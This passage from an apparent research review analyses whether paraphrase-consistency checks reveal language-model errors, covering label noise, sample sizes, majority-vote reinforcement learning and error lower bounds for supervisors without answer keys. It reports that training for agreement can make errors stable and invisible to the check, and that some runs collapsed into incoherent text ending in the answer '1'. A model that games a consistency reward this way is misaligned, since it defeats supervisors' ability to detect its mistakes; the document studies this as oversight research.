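Accuracy is 82 to 87% on consistent tasks and 41 to 65% on inconsistent ones. For Claude, difficulty could account for nearly all of the gap. If its accuracy were 98% on easy tasks, 75% on medium ones and 25% on hard ones, regardless of consistency, its overall accuracy would be roughly the 81.5% it actually achieved. Its consistent tasks were 119 easy, 16 medium and 20 hard, and its inconsistent ones were 9, 11 and 12. With that mix, its accuracy would be 86% on consistent tasks and 63% on inconsistent ones, close to the actual 86% and 60%. Gemini's gap is harder to explain this way because it remains large on both easy and medium tasks.

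The study's definition of difficulty makes the easy column less informative than it looks. If Claude gets a task wrong in all ten runs, the average accuracy of the four models can't exceed 75%, so the task can't count as easy. This excludes the stable errors on easy questions that we would expect from Hägele and colleagues' results. A fairer measure of difficulty would leave out the model being tested.

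On hard tasks, three of the four models were less accurate when they were consistent than when they were inconsistent. Models were consistent on a hard task in 61 cases, and the study scored 52 of those wrong. About 30% of those 52 were marking errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key has "Pasek & Paul". With more lenient answer matching, every model was more accurate on hard tasks when it was consistent, by 9 to 16 points. But about 36 of the 61 cases remain wrong, so consistency on a hard task is still poor evidence that an answer is right.

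Across all difficulties, these results partly support both views. Consistent tasks made up 25% of Llama's errors but 61% of Claude's, so a consistency check would miss a much larger share of Claude's errors. But if three or more sequences count as a flag, the flag ratio is about 1.1 for Llama and 2 for Claude.

### Missing knowledge and learned misconceptions

Accuracy-based measures of difficulty group together two kinds of error that have opposite effects on the paraphrase check. If a model has never learned the year in which a minor singer released a record, its answer may change when the question is reworded. If it has learned something false, it may give the same wrong answer to every wording.

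One of the statistics questions in Wu and colleagues' study shows how a misconception works. House values in a city have a standard deviation of $23,000, and the assessment office raises every value by $5,000. The standard deviation is still $23,000, because adding the same amount to every value doesn't change the spread. A model that applies the false rule that the standard deviation also rises by $5,000 will answer $28,000, which is one of the options, even if it has all the facts about the houses. Rewording the question won't change that answer, because it doesn't correct the rule.

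The distinction explains some results better than difficulty does. The statistics questions and SimpleQA are both hard for many models, but the study finds a cluster of biased questions in the first and mostly unlearned ones in the second. Hägele and colleagues' results add another source of error, slips in long reasoning, which can make answers vary even when the model has the knowledge it needs.

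But the two kinds of ignorance overlap. A larger model may have learned just enough to name the most famous person in a field, and so give the same wrong answer every time without having been trained on anything false. This would fit the decline on SimpleQA in three of the four families, where missing knowledge should have kept the check working. Multiple-choice questions can also hide missing knowledge, because a model without the relevant knowledge may still favour one letter.

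A supervisor therefore can't judge how well the check will work in a field from the model's accuracy there alone. If a model is equally accurate in two fields, the check should catch more errors in the one where the facts are obscure than in the one where popular sources repeat the same mistake.

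## Can the measurements be trusted when few answers are wrong?

Measuring how well paraphrase stability separates right from wrong answers requires wrong answers, and strong models give few of them. With only a handful of errors, chance can change the result substantially. Mistakes in the answer key and in the paraphrases also matter more, because they don't become rarer as models improve. Any of these problems can make the separation seem to weaken when it hasn't, or hide a real decline.

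### Eight wrong answers

In the test by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 got 8 of 143 MATH-500 problems wrong, and the paraphrase check flagged 3 of those 8 answers as unstable. That is 37.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 76%. The check also flagged 8% of the right answers, so its AUROC could be anywhere from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.84, which would be very good.

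None of Qwen3 14B's eight wrong answers had a flag, compared with three of the other model's eight. That difference could be due to chance, because three flags placed at random on the 16 wrong answers would all land on the same model one time in five. With reasoning mode on, the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models got every original problem right, so AUROC can't be calculated for them.

GSM8K provides more wrong answers, but still only about 40 to 60 for each of the strongest models. Qwen3 32B with reasoning off has an AUROC of 0.57, with a standard error of about 0.034 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.63. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.60. If we treat the two results as independent, the true change from the smaller model to the larger could be anything from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.05. The flat trend on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

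### How many errors a comparison needs

Suppose the check's AUROC is 0.65 for one model and 0.60 for its successor, and that 10% of right answers carry a flag in both cases. The formula for a yes/no flag, ½(1 + w − r), then gives flagged shares of wrong answers, w, of 40% and 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the usual 5% significance level, each model must give about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.4(0.6) + 0.3(0.7)] / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

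wrong answers. The first bracket holds the standard normal values for the significance level and the 80% chance, and the second adds up the sampling variances of the two shares. The calculation ignores the uncertainty in the right answers, which is small when there are many of them.

| Accuracy | Questions needed for 353 wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 1,800 |
| 95% | about 7,100 |
| 99% | about 35,000 |

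A comparison can't reliably detect a fall smaller than about 0.12 when each model gives only about 57 wrong answers, roughly as many as GPT-4.1 gave on GSM8K. Adding rewordings gives each question a finer stability score, but it doesn't produce more wrong answers to the original wording.

Zhang and colleagues' finance test had 2,014 wrong answers, which is plenty by this standard, although several may be answers to variants of the same question. Its AUROC of 0.66 is therefore one of the more reliable figures for recent models. However, the test included no older models for comparison.

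### Right answers that the key marks wrong

Suppose a strong model answers 1,000 questions and makes 10 real errors. Another 20 questions have a faulty answer key, so the model's right answers to them are marked wrong. The check flags half of the real errors and 5% of the right answers.

The true AUROC is ½(1 + 0.5 − 0.05) = 0.725. But the researcher counts 30 answers as wrong, 20 of which are mislabelled. The check flags 5 of the 10 real errors and, on average, 1 of the 20 mislabelled answers. That is 6 out of 30, or 20%, so the measured AUROC is ½(1 + 0.2 − 0.05) = 0.575. The measured miss rate is 80%, while the true one is 50%.

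Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved a general version of this result. Let α be the share of the answers marked wrong that are really right, and β the share of those marked right that are really wrong. Their formula can be rearranged as

measured AUROC − ½ = (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − ½)

Label noise shrinks the distance from chance by a fixed factor. In the example, α is 20/30 and β is 0, so the measured distance is a third of the true one, 0.075 instead of 0.225.

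This result was useful to Menon and colleagues, who wanted to train classifiers, because a score that beats another on noisy labels also beats it on clean ones. Label noise shrinks both AUROCs' distances from 0.5 by the same factor. For the same reason, it doesn't change which of two checks scores higher on one model's answers. It can change which of two models scores higher, because α rises as real errors become rarer. The table keeps the 20 faulty labels and the true AUROC of 0.725 fixed and changes only the number of real errors.

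| Real errors | Answers marked wrong | Share of those that are really right | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 220 | 9% | 0.705 |
| 50 | 70 | 29% | 0.661 |
| 10 | 30 | 67% | 0.575 |

A researcher who tested these three models would report a steady decline, though the check works equally well on all of them.

### How often the key or the question is at fault

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) measured this noise. They gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to a range of leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. For one benchmark of questions about images, they relabelled everything instead. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. The last column of the table gives the share of the models' original errors that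 disappeared as a result.

| Benchmark | Questions inspected | Removed | Answer corrected | Errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| HotpotQA | 250 | 66 | 6 | 91% |
| MMLU high-school maths | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |

Nobody inspected the questions on which every model agreed with the answer key, so some faults will remain among them.

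The shares are averages over 24 models, and the share on GSM8K is probably higher for the strongest models. On the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions, o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and the better version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each made only one to three errors. Faults in the benchmark had added about five apparent errors to the average model's count. If they add as many for a strong model that makes two real errors, about 70% of its apparent errors are not real, close to the two-thirds in the invented example. At two real errors per 274 questions, collecting 353 real errors would take about 48,000 questions, and GSM8K has roughly 8,500. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones presumably make even fewer real errors.

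Not all the remaining errors are noise, though. Vendrow and colleagues found that three models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so even after correctly working out the order. An error like that may well depend on the phrase "what happened second", so rewording the question could expose it.

### Bad questions can also flatter the check

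The formula assumes that the check flags mislabelled right answers as often as other right answers. That is reasonable when the question is clear and the key is wrong. In one SVAMP problem, you have 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags you have, but the answer key is 2. A competent model will answer 14 to every wording, and the benchmark will record a stable error.

However, most of the faults in SVAMP and GSM8K are of another kind. In one GSM8K problem, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The question is how many cows are then in eight of the stalls. The answer is 192 if there are ten stalls and 176 if there are twenty. A rewording might easily switch a model from one reading to the other, so the check would flag the question.

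If the check flagged 12 of the 20 faulty questions in the earlier example instead of 1, it would flag 17 of the 30 answers marked wrong. The measured AUROC would then be 0.76, above the true 0.725, so the noise would hide a real decline instead of creating a false one.

Something like this may have happened on SVAMP. If 77% of the answers marked wrong were a random sample of right answers, no check could score above 0.615. Yet the context-based score that Wu and colleagues tested reached 0.95 for the largest Llama model. Their sample and prompts may have left a larger share of real errors among the answers marked wrong. If not, the score must have picked out badly written questions, on which the model's answers shifted. Warnings about ambiguous questions might help a supervisor, but they aren't evidence that the check detects a model's own mistakes.

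### Faulty rewordings put a floor under false alarms

A rewording that changes the question produces a false alarm no matter how good the model is. Suppose such rewordings affect 20% of questions, and the flag depends on whether each answer matches the key, as it does in the GSM8K figures. The table compares a weak model with a much better one.

| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a flag | 60% | 40% |
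| Right answers with a flag, sound rewordings | 20% | 2% |
| Right answers with a flag, as measured | 36% | 22% |
| True flag ratio | 3 | 20 |
| Measured flag ratio | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The floor hides almost all of a large improvement in how informative a flag is to the supervisor. It also lowers the measured AUROC from 0.70 to 0.62 for the weak model and from 0.69 to 0.59 for the strong one.

Such a floor may explain why the check flags about a quarter of right answers on GSM8K for all the strong models Faghih and colleagues tested. If it flags 26% of right answers, the flag ratio can't exceed 3.8, even if it flags every wrong answer.

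The average accuracies in the same study support the same conclusion. All 20 model settings tested on GSM8K scored 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points lower on the rewordings than on the originals, and the loss was about as large for strong models as for weak ones. If the original were just one wording among many, there should be no consistent loss. On TruthfulQA, where human annotators disputed the fewest rewordings, some models lost accuracy and others gained it.

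With reasoning on, each of the four Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters had three MATH-500 problems that it solved in the original wording but got wrong in most rewordings. The published percentages imply that the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models got every rewording of those three problems wrong. It would be odd for a model with a perfect score on the originals to do that if the rewordings were sound. The study doesn't identify the problems, so the three may differ between models.

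Memorisation is the main alternative explanation. A model that saw the original problems in training could do better on them than on any rewording, however faithful. Faghih and colleagues reply that models also solve rewordings after failing the original, so memorisation can't explain everything, though it could still explain part of the accuracy lost on reworded problems. The strong models might also do worse on the same phrasings.

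The high agreement in the human validation is evidence against a large floor but doesn't rule one out. If the 7.6% of GSM8K rewordings that annotators disputed are spread at random, nearly half of all questions have at least one. With the stricter filter that also required GPT-5's approval, the figure falls to 16%. Only some disputed rewordings change the answer, so these figures are rough upper limits on the share of questions with a rewording that does.

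Strictness alone doesn't seem to make a filter good. Requiring approval from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini left only 4.4 rewordings per question, but it removed fewer of GPT-4.1's mismatches than the GPT-5 filter did. Faghih and colleagues did not publish the shares of right and wrong answers flagged under either filter, so the size of the floor is unknown.

When several models fail the same altered question, the alteration can be to blame. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), human reviewers examined 30 failures that models shared after researchers added noise to multiple-choice questions. They attributed 21 to the noise and kept 9 as possible faults in the benchmark. Adding noise is cruder than paraphrasing, so the proportion may not hold for paraphrases.

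### A fair test across model generations

A fair test should give each model questions that it gets right at about the same rate, say 70% of the time. About 1,200 questions would then supply the 353 wrong answers. Label noise would also have little effect. Even if 2% of the labels were faulty and each of them marked a right answer as wrong, a true AUROC of 0.65 would be measured as 0.64.

The questions should come from graded levels of one kind of task, such as arithmetic problems with more and more steps. Researchers can use a pilot sample to find a suitable level for each model, then test it on fresh questions from that level. If they instead picked questions because the model had failed them, they would select too many wordings that it failed by chance, and it would look unstable when asked again. All the models should also answer one common set of questions, because a supervisor may want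 to know how an upgrade changes the check on the same job.

Collecting the questions that current models fail can also bring in questions with faulty labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image benchmarks built this way. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. The rate in ImageNet-A was 10%, no higher than in ImageNet itself, so the problem is avoidable.

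Newer benchmarks can still have wrong labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that faults in GSM8K and the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro were copied unchanged into later benchmarks built on them, sometimes across many generated variants. Rewording a question copies faults in the same way, because each version keeps the original answer key. For the graded arithmetic problems, a program could compute the answers and fill in several templates that people have checked for equal meaning. This would remove most faults in both labels and rewordings. But these problems contain no popular misconceptions, so the test would also need factual questions with answer keys that experts have checked.

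For those, reviewers could inspect every question on which strong models disagree with the answer key, as Vendrow and colleagues did, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate what they missed. They should judge the rewordings without knowing which answers the check flagged. If they looked for faulty rewordings only where the check had flagged a right answer, they would lower the flagged share of right answers without changing the share for wrong answers, and make the check look better than it is.

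Every question should have the same number of rewordings, because each extra one is another chance of a flag. The test should compare the answers themselves, so that two different wrong numbers count as a disagreement, and it should count refusals separately. For each model, researchers should publish how many right and wrong answers were flagged and how many were not. Anyone can then calculate the flag ratio, the miss rate and the AUROC from those four counts, with margins of error.

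## What happens to the signal when models are trained to be stable

A model's answers can become stable because the model has learned more or because its training rewarded consistent answers across paraphrases. A paraphrase check gives the same result in both cases, but only the first is a reason to trust the answers more.

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to 60% of the wordings of a question and the right answer to the other 40%. Someone who tries five wordings will see a disagreement 91% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵ − 0.4⁵). Training can remove that disagreement by teaching the model the fact it was missing, so that it answers every wording correctly, or by pushing it towards its own majority answer, so that it answers every wording incorrectly. In the second case the error is stable, and comparing answers across wordings no longer reveals it.

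If the percentages were reversed, the same training would raise accuracy on the question from 60% to 100%. Majority answers are often right, so training towards them can reduce errors overall while hiding those that remain. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions, getting 800 right in every wording, 150 right in 60% of wordings and 50 right in 40%. Whenever it gets a particular question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer, and the check uses enough rewordings to flag all 200 questions with mixed answers.

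| | Before | After training towards the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong answers with a flag | 90 | 0 |
| Right answers with a flag | 110 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.50 |

If nobody acts on the flags, the training is a clear gain. But a supervisor who reviewed all 200 flagged answers by hand could have corrected every error before training, and has no way to find the remaining 50 afterwards. Taking a majority vote when the model answers would also cut the errors to 50 and would keep the flags, but it requires several answers per question instead of one.

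### RoParQ

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained small models to answer consistently when a question is reworded. The multiple-choice questions came from three general-knowledge benchmarks and one mathematics benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reworded every question, giving three wordings including the original. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, then answered each wording eight times, with the options in a different order each time. Choi kept a question only if the judge was right in all eight orders for one or two of the three wordings. Choi used 70% of the remaining 10,274 questions for training and 15% for testing.

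The consistency measure, XParaCon, starts from a model's accuracy on each wording of a question. Choi takes the standard deviation of the three accuracies and averages it over all questions:

XParaCon = −log₂(mean standard deviation)

A score of 2 means an average deviation of 0.25, and each further point halves it.

Choi used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and trained only the smallest model in each family. The model's instructions were to restate the question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option was still correct.

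| Model | Knowledge: accuracy | Knowledge: XParaCon | Maths: accuracy | Maths: XParaCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 2.19 | 73.8% | 1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 79.8% | 2.63 | 68.5% | 2.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.9% | 3.22 | 86.3% | 3.11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.2% | 3.27 | 93.4% | 3.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% | 2.66 | 34.4% | 2.73 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 73.5% | 2.85 | 40.5% | 2.62 |
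| Mistral Small 24B | 85.5% | 3.12 | 89.9% | 3.44 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% | 2.85 | 94.2% | 4.49 |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned | 82.1% | 2.92 | 95.1% | 4.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 86.6% | 3.14 | 93.5% | 4.03 |

Larger models were more consistent, except for Qwen3 on mathematics. Fine-tuning raised both accuracy and consistency in four of the six comparisons. On general knowledge, it closed only about 43% of the consistency gap between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and less of the gap in the other two families. Choi still concludes that fine-tuning can make small models about as consistent as much larger ones.

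Even these gains may be partly artificial. The fine-tuned models were prompted to paraphrase the question first, while the others got a plain prompt. Choi had also selected questions on which Llama 8B was inconsistent, so almost any change to that model would tend to raise its score, and it did show the largest gain on general knowledge.

Choi does not report the stability of wrong answers separately, and it can't be worked out from XParaCon, because a question that a model gets wrong in every wording has a standard deviation of 0, the same as one it always gets right. On mathematics, Mistral 7B scored well above Llama 8B for consistency but had less than half its accuracy. The selection also removed every question that the judge did not get fully right in any wording, which would include any that it consistently got wrong.

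After fine-tuning, Llama 8B became more consistent on mathematics and lost five points of accuracy. This could happen if training made the model consistently wrong on questions it had previously answered correctly in some phrasings and incorrectly in others, but the averages don't show whether it did.

### Majority answers as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward usually depends on an answer key. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the key with the model's own majority answer. They sampled 64 answers to each test question and gave a reward of 1 to answers that matched the most common one and 0 to the rest. All 64 answers respond to the same wording of the question, so the method rewards self-consistency directly and paraphrase stability only indirectly.

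This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Afterwards, a single answer from the model was right more often than the original model's majority vote, so training did more than make the model repeat its original majority answers.

The gains were smaller on harder problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 45 points on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 17 on the hardest. On the science questions of GPQA, none of the six main models gained more than 5 points, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4. GPQA's multiple-choice format may have limited the gains, because the method benefits from wrong answers that differ from one another.

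Zuo and colleagues show on AIME 2024 that rewarding answers for matching the most common one can give mostly correct rewards even when that answer is usually wrong. At the start of training, the most common answer was right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of all answers, so most wrong answers didn't match it and got no reward, just as they would have if graded against the correct answers.

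The 60/40 question has no such protection. Training rewards all the wrong answers and none of the right ones, so every reward is incorrect. Larger Qwen3 models' wrong answers matched one another more often on GSM8K, which suggests the protection could weaken as models improve.

### Why a wrong majority can still correct itself

For a single question, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority reward drives the probability of the model's most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this problem from an unlucky sample, in which the vote misses the model's most common answer. On the 60/40 question, where the right answer is the less common one, a vote over five answers picks it 32% of the time. A larger sample would miss the most common answer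 less often, so on this question it would reinforce the wrong answer more reliably.

But a model trains on many questions at once. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The rest came from the other questions in the same training step, which update the same weights. Wrong labels mostly pushed the weights in unrelated directions, so their effects cancelled out.

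Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model without instruction training, on majority answers for 20 steps. They then tested it on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in the training set. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66. Drawing new samples without training would have changed only about a third as many. The 60/40 example therefore overstates the danger of a few isolated wrong majorities.

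Errors that share a cause do more damage than random ones. When the researchers reversed 20% of the correct rewards at random, the average direction of training stayed the same, but it changed drastically when they reversed the same share by a rule based on answer length. They expect majority rewards to do worst where many questions involve the same misconception. A paraphrase check is also weak there.

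### When training goes on too long

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used a majority reward over much longer runs. At its best, this training roughly doubled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on held-out competition problems. With two of the three training sets, the best accuracy matched that from training on true answers.

On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model's reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model was writing incoherent text followed by the final answer "1", whatever the question. This model would score as perfectly stable on a paraphrase check. The reward permits this outcome because a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent.

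A milder version appeared when the researchers trained directly on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model's accuracy stayed high, but it settled on a single answer to nearly every problem. Much as in the 1,000-question example, this left almost no disagreement to flag the remaining errors.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports collapse under prolonged training with majority or confidence rewards in every model tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which remained stable only with the majority reward. Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse within their training budget by taking labels from a fixed copy of the original model or by using only the easiest third of DAPO. They could also stop near the peak by tracking accuracy on a labelled 1% of DAPO. They could not have used agreement alone to decide when to stop, because it kept rising as accuracy fell.

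### Rewarding agreement between a question and its rewording

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tried a reward much closer to the paraphrase check. Another model rewords each question, and the model in training answers each version eight times. The majority answer to each version then serves as the label for the other. This should reduce the reward for errors that depend on one phrasing, but errors that survive rewording still earn reward on both versions.

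The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after training on two different sets of problems.

| Model | Training set | Before | True answers | Majority, same wording | Majority, other wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B Base | MATH | 72.4% | 82.6% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 4B Base | MATH | 71.2% | 78.6% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH | 39.2% | 47.0% | 46.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3 8B Base | DAPO | 72.4% | 86.6% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
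| Qwen3 4B Base | DAPO | 71.2% | 83.6% | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | DAPO | 39.2% | 49.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

On the MATH training set, the rewording method beat the ordinary majority reward on all three models and came close to or surpassed training on true answers. Training stayed stable with the rewording method but collapsed with the majority reward. On DAPO, training collapsed with both methods, and training on true answers scored 3 to 10 points higher than the rewording method.

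Training a model with a majority reward can make its final answer contradict its reasoning. Asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, one model trained this way correctly worked out 109 + 33 = 142 and then gave 0 as its final answer.

A model trained only to agree across paraphrases can learn to give every question the same answer. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer "Yes" to every question about medical images, which reduced its accuracy to chance. Training on correct answers as well fixed the problem.

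### Narrower answers, even with true labels

Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers more alike even when the reward comes from a ground-truth answer key. Wilson and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on MATH-500, using the same model and training questions for both.

| Reward | Gain in accuracy, single answer | Gain in accuracy, vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
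| True answer | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

A vote can beat a single answer only if the answers differ. Under both rewards, accuracy rose far more for single answers than for the vote, which suggests that the model's answers to each question became more alike.

In the run that used true answers, the share of answers that matched the majority stayed 9 to 10 points above the share that were right. In the run that used majority answers, the gap grew from 9 points to 15, so more of the agreement was on wrong answers. This is the most direct evidence here that rewarding agreement makes it a weaker sign of correctness. However, it comes from short runs on a single model, and it concerns agreement across repeated samples rather than across paraphrases.

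Training models to be stable makes it harder to compare model generations. If a newer model has had more reinforcement learning, some of its extra stability may come from that training rather than from wider knowledge. To separate the two, its developers would need to publish results from before and after the training.

### The case for training models to be stable

Users have good reason to want stable answers, since two people who ask a company's assistant the same question in different words should not get conflicting instructions. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) studies systems that look up documents before answering. It reports that training them for consistency alone also improved their accuracy on TriviaQA. Its explanation is that correct answers recur across paraphrases more readily than invented ones, so training for agreement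 tends to favour correct answers.

The paper acknowledges that this training can produce consistent wrong answers, but argues that they are better than inconsistent ones because they are more predictable. That is reasonable for developers, who can reproduce and fix a predictable error once they know about it. But for a supervisor without an answer key, inconsistency may be the only sign of an error.

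The two studies closest to the question, one by Choi and one by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, don't measure how much of that clue remains after such training. Neither reports how many right and wrong answers a paraphrase check would flag before and after training, although both had the models and rewordings needed to count them.

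## What the check can still do when no human knows the answer

If a model gives conflicting answers to two faithful rewordings of a question with one right answer, at least one of the answers is wrong. This holds for any model, including one that can answer many questions its supervisor can't, so the check can find errors without an answer key. It can't confirm that an answer is right, because a model can give the same wrong answer to both rewordings.

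### A lower bound on the error rate

Disagreement also sets a minimum on how often a model is wrong. Suppose a model answers six wordings of the palace problem and gives 612 four times and 22 twice. Only one number can be right, so at least two of the answers are wrong. A supervisor could work this out without being able to solve the problem. In fact, four answers are wrong, because the correct answer is 22.

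In general, let m be the share of a question's wordings that get the commonest answer, and θ, as before, the share that get the right one. The right answer can't be commoner than the commonest answer, so θ ≤ m. The model's error rate on that question is 1 − θ, which is therefore at least 1 − m. Averaged over all questions,

error rate ≥ 1 − average m

Faghih and colleagues published the average of m for GSM8K, treating different wrong numbers as different answers. They did not calculate the bound, so the minimum error rates and the last column below come from arithmetic on their figures. The actual error rates are averages over all wordings.

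| Model | Average m | Minimum error rate | Actual error rate | Share of errors within the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 66.7% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 80% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 83.0% | 17.0% | 22.6% | 75% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.7% | 10.3% | 14.4% | 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.9% | 9.1% | 13.0% | 70% |
| Qwen3 14B | 92.4% | 7.6% | 11.0% | 69% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.6% | 7.4% | 11.1% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.6% | 6.4% | 10.3% | 62% |

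The hidden share of errors grows slowly, from a fifth to a third as the Qwen3 models become about fifty times larger. Even for GPT-4.1, the bound accounts for most of the errors.

A supervisor who knows none of the answers can also use the bound to disprove a claim about accuracy, since accuracy can't exceed the average of m. If a developer says that a model is right 99% of the time on some kind of question, but in a fair sample the model gives its most common answer to each question for only 95% of the wordings on average, the claim is false for those wordings.

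The bound misses no errors when the most common answer to a question is right, because θ then equals m. When that answer is wrong, the bound misses m − θ, which is a third of the answers in the example with six wordings. Taking a vote across wordings and keeping the most common answer may well improve accuracy, but the minimum error rate for the voted answers is zero, because every one of them could be right.

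### Faulty rewordings and the bound

The guarantee depends on the wordings having the same meaning. People can often check this even when they can't answer the question, because comparing two questions is usually easier than answering either.

On GSM8K, faulty rewordings may make the bound look more complete than it is for strong models. Suppose again that 3% of the wordings have a different correct answer, and that the model gets them right. Three percentage points of both the minimum and the actual error rate are then correct answers counted as errors. Removing them leaves GPT-4.1 with a minimum of 3.4% and an actual rate of 7.3%, so the bound accounts for 47% of the real errors instead of 62%. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the same correction only changes 80% to 78%. The 3% is a guess, but any such correction makes the share of errors the bound misses grow faster as models improve than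 the table shows.

### Why nobody can estimate the hidden share without labels

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, each worded several ways, and for 900 of them it gives the same answer to every wording. Those 900 answers could all be right or all be wrong, and the supervisor couldn't tell which from the answers alone. More rewordings may reveal more disagreements, but estimating how many errors would survive every rewording requires other information.

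A supervisor can estimate what share of a model's errors the bound captures by testing the model on questions that people can mark. Suppose that share is two-thirds, and the bound gives a minimum error rate of 10% on the questions nobody can answer. The supervisor might then estimate a true error rate of 15%. This assumes that the bound captures the same share of errors on both sets. If it captures only 40% of the errors on the unanswerable questions, the true rate is 25%.

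The figures from Faghih and colleagues allow a small test of this assumption. If nobody could mark MATH-500, each model's error rate there could be estimated by dividing its minimum by the share measured on GSM8K.

| Model | Minimum on MATH-500 | Estimate using GSM8K | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 26.2% | 33% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.3% | 9% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 14% | 21.7% |
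| GPT-4.1 | 3.8% | 6% | 9.5% |

The estimate is too low for all 13 of the study's main models. GPT-4.1's minimum accounts for only 40% of its errors on MATH-500, compared with 62% on GSM8K. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since each model answered only about 140 problems. The number of surviving rewordings may also differ between the two benchmarks, and with fewer wordings, the most common answer tends to make up a larger share of the answers.

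Even so, this was an easy case, because both benchmarks consist of mathematics problems with known answers. Applying the result to questions that nobody can answer is a larger extrapolation, and it isn't clear in which direction it would be wrong. The bound should work well where the model merely lacks knowledge, but badly where it has learned a misconception.

### Handing the disagreement back to the model

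A disagreement doesn't show which answer is wrong. To resolve disagreements, Faghih and colleagues had the model write several paraphrases of the question and then give one final answer with all of them in its context. They tested this on part of SimpleQA, where a model may also decline to answer.

| Model | Right, original prompt | Right, with paraphrases | Wrong, original prompt | Wrong, with paraphrases |
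|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% | 12.3% | 39.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 18.4% | 25.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% | 4.0% | 48.3% | 76.3% |

Six of the seven models gave more right answers, which the researchers count as an improvement. But GPT-3.5's right answers rose by 3 points and its wrong answers by 29, because it declined far fewer questions. That leaves a supervisor who can't tell right answers from wrong ones worse off. GPT-4.1 gave slightly more right answers with almost no increase in wrong ones. The method also replaces several answers with one, so the supervisor no longer sees where they disagreed. It is safer to keep the separate answers and use expert time or experiments on the questions where they conflict.

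### Checks across related questions

A model that gives the same wrong answer to every rewording of a question may still contradict that answer when it responds to other questions. For example, the model answers 612 to every wording of the palace problem. The supervisor can use that answer to write a new question: if 295 people came on one day and 612 more than that came on the next, how many came on the next day? If the model correctly answers 907, the 612 must be wrong, because the original question said that 317 people came on the next day.

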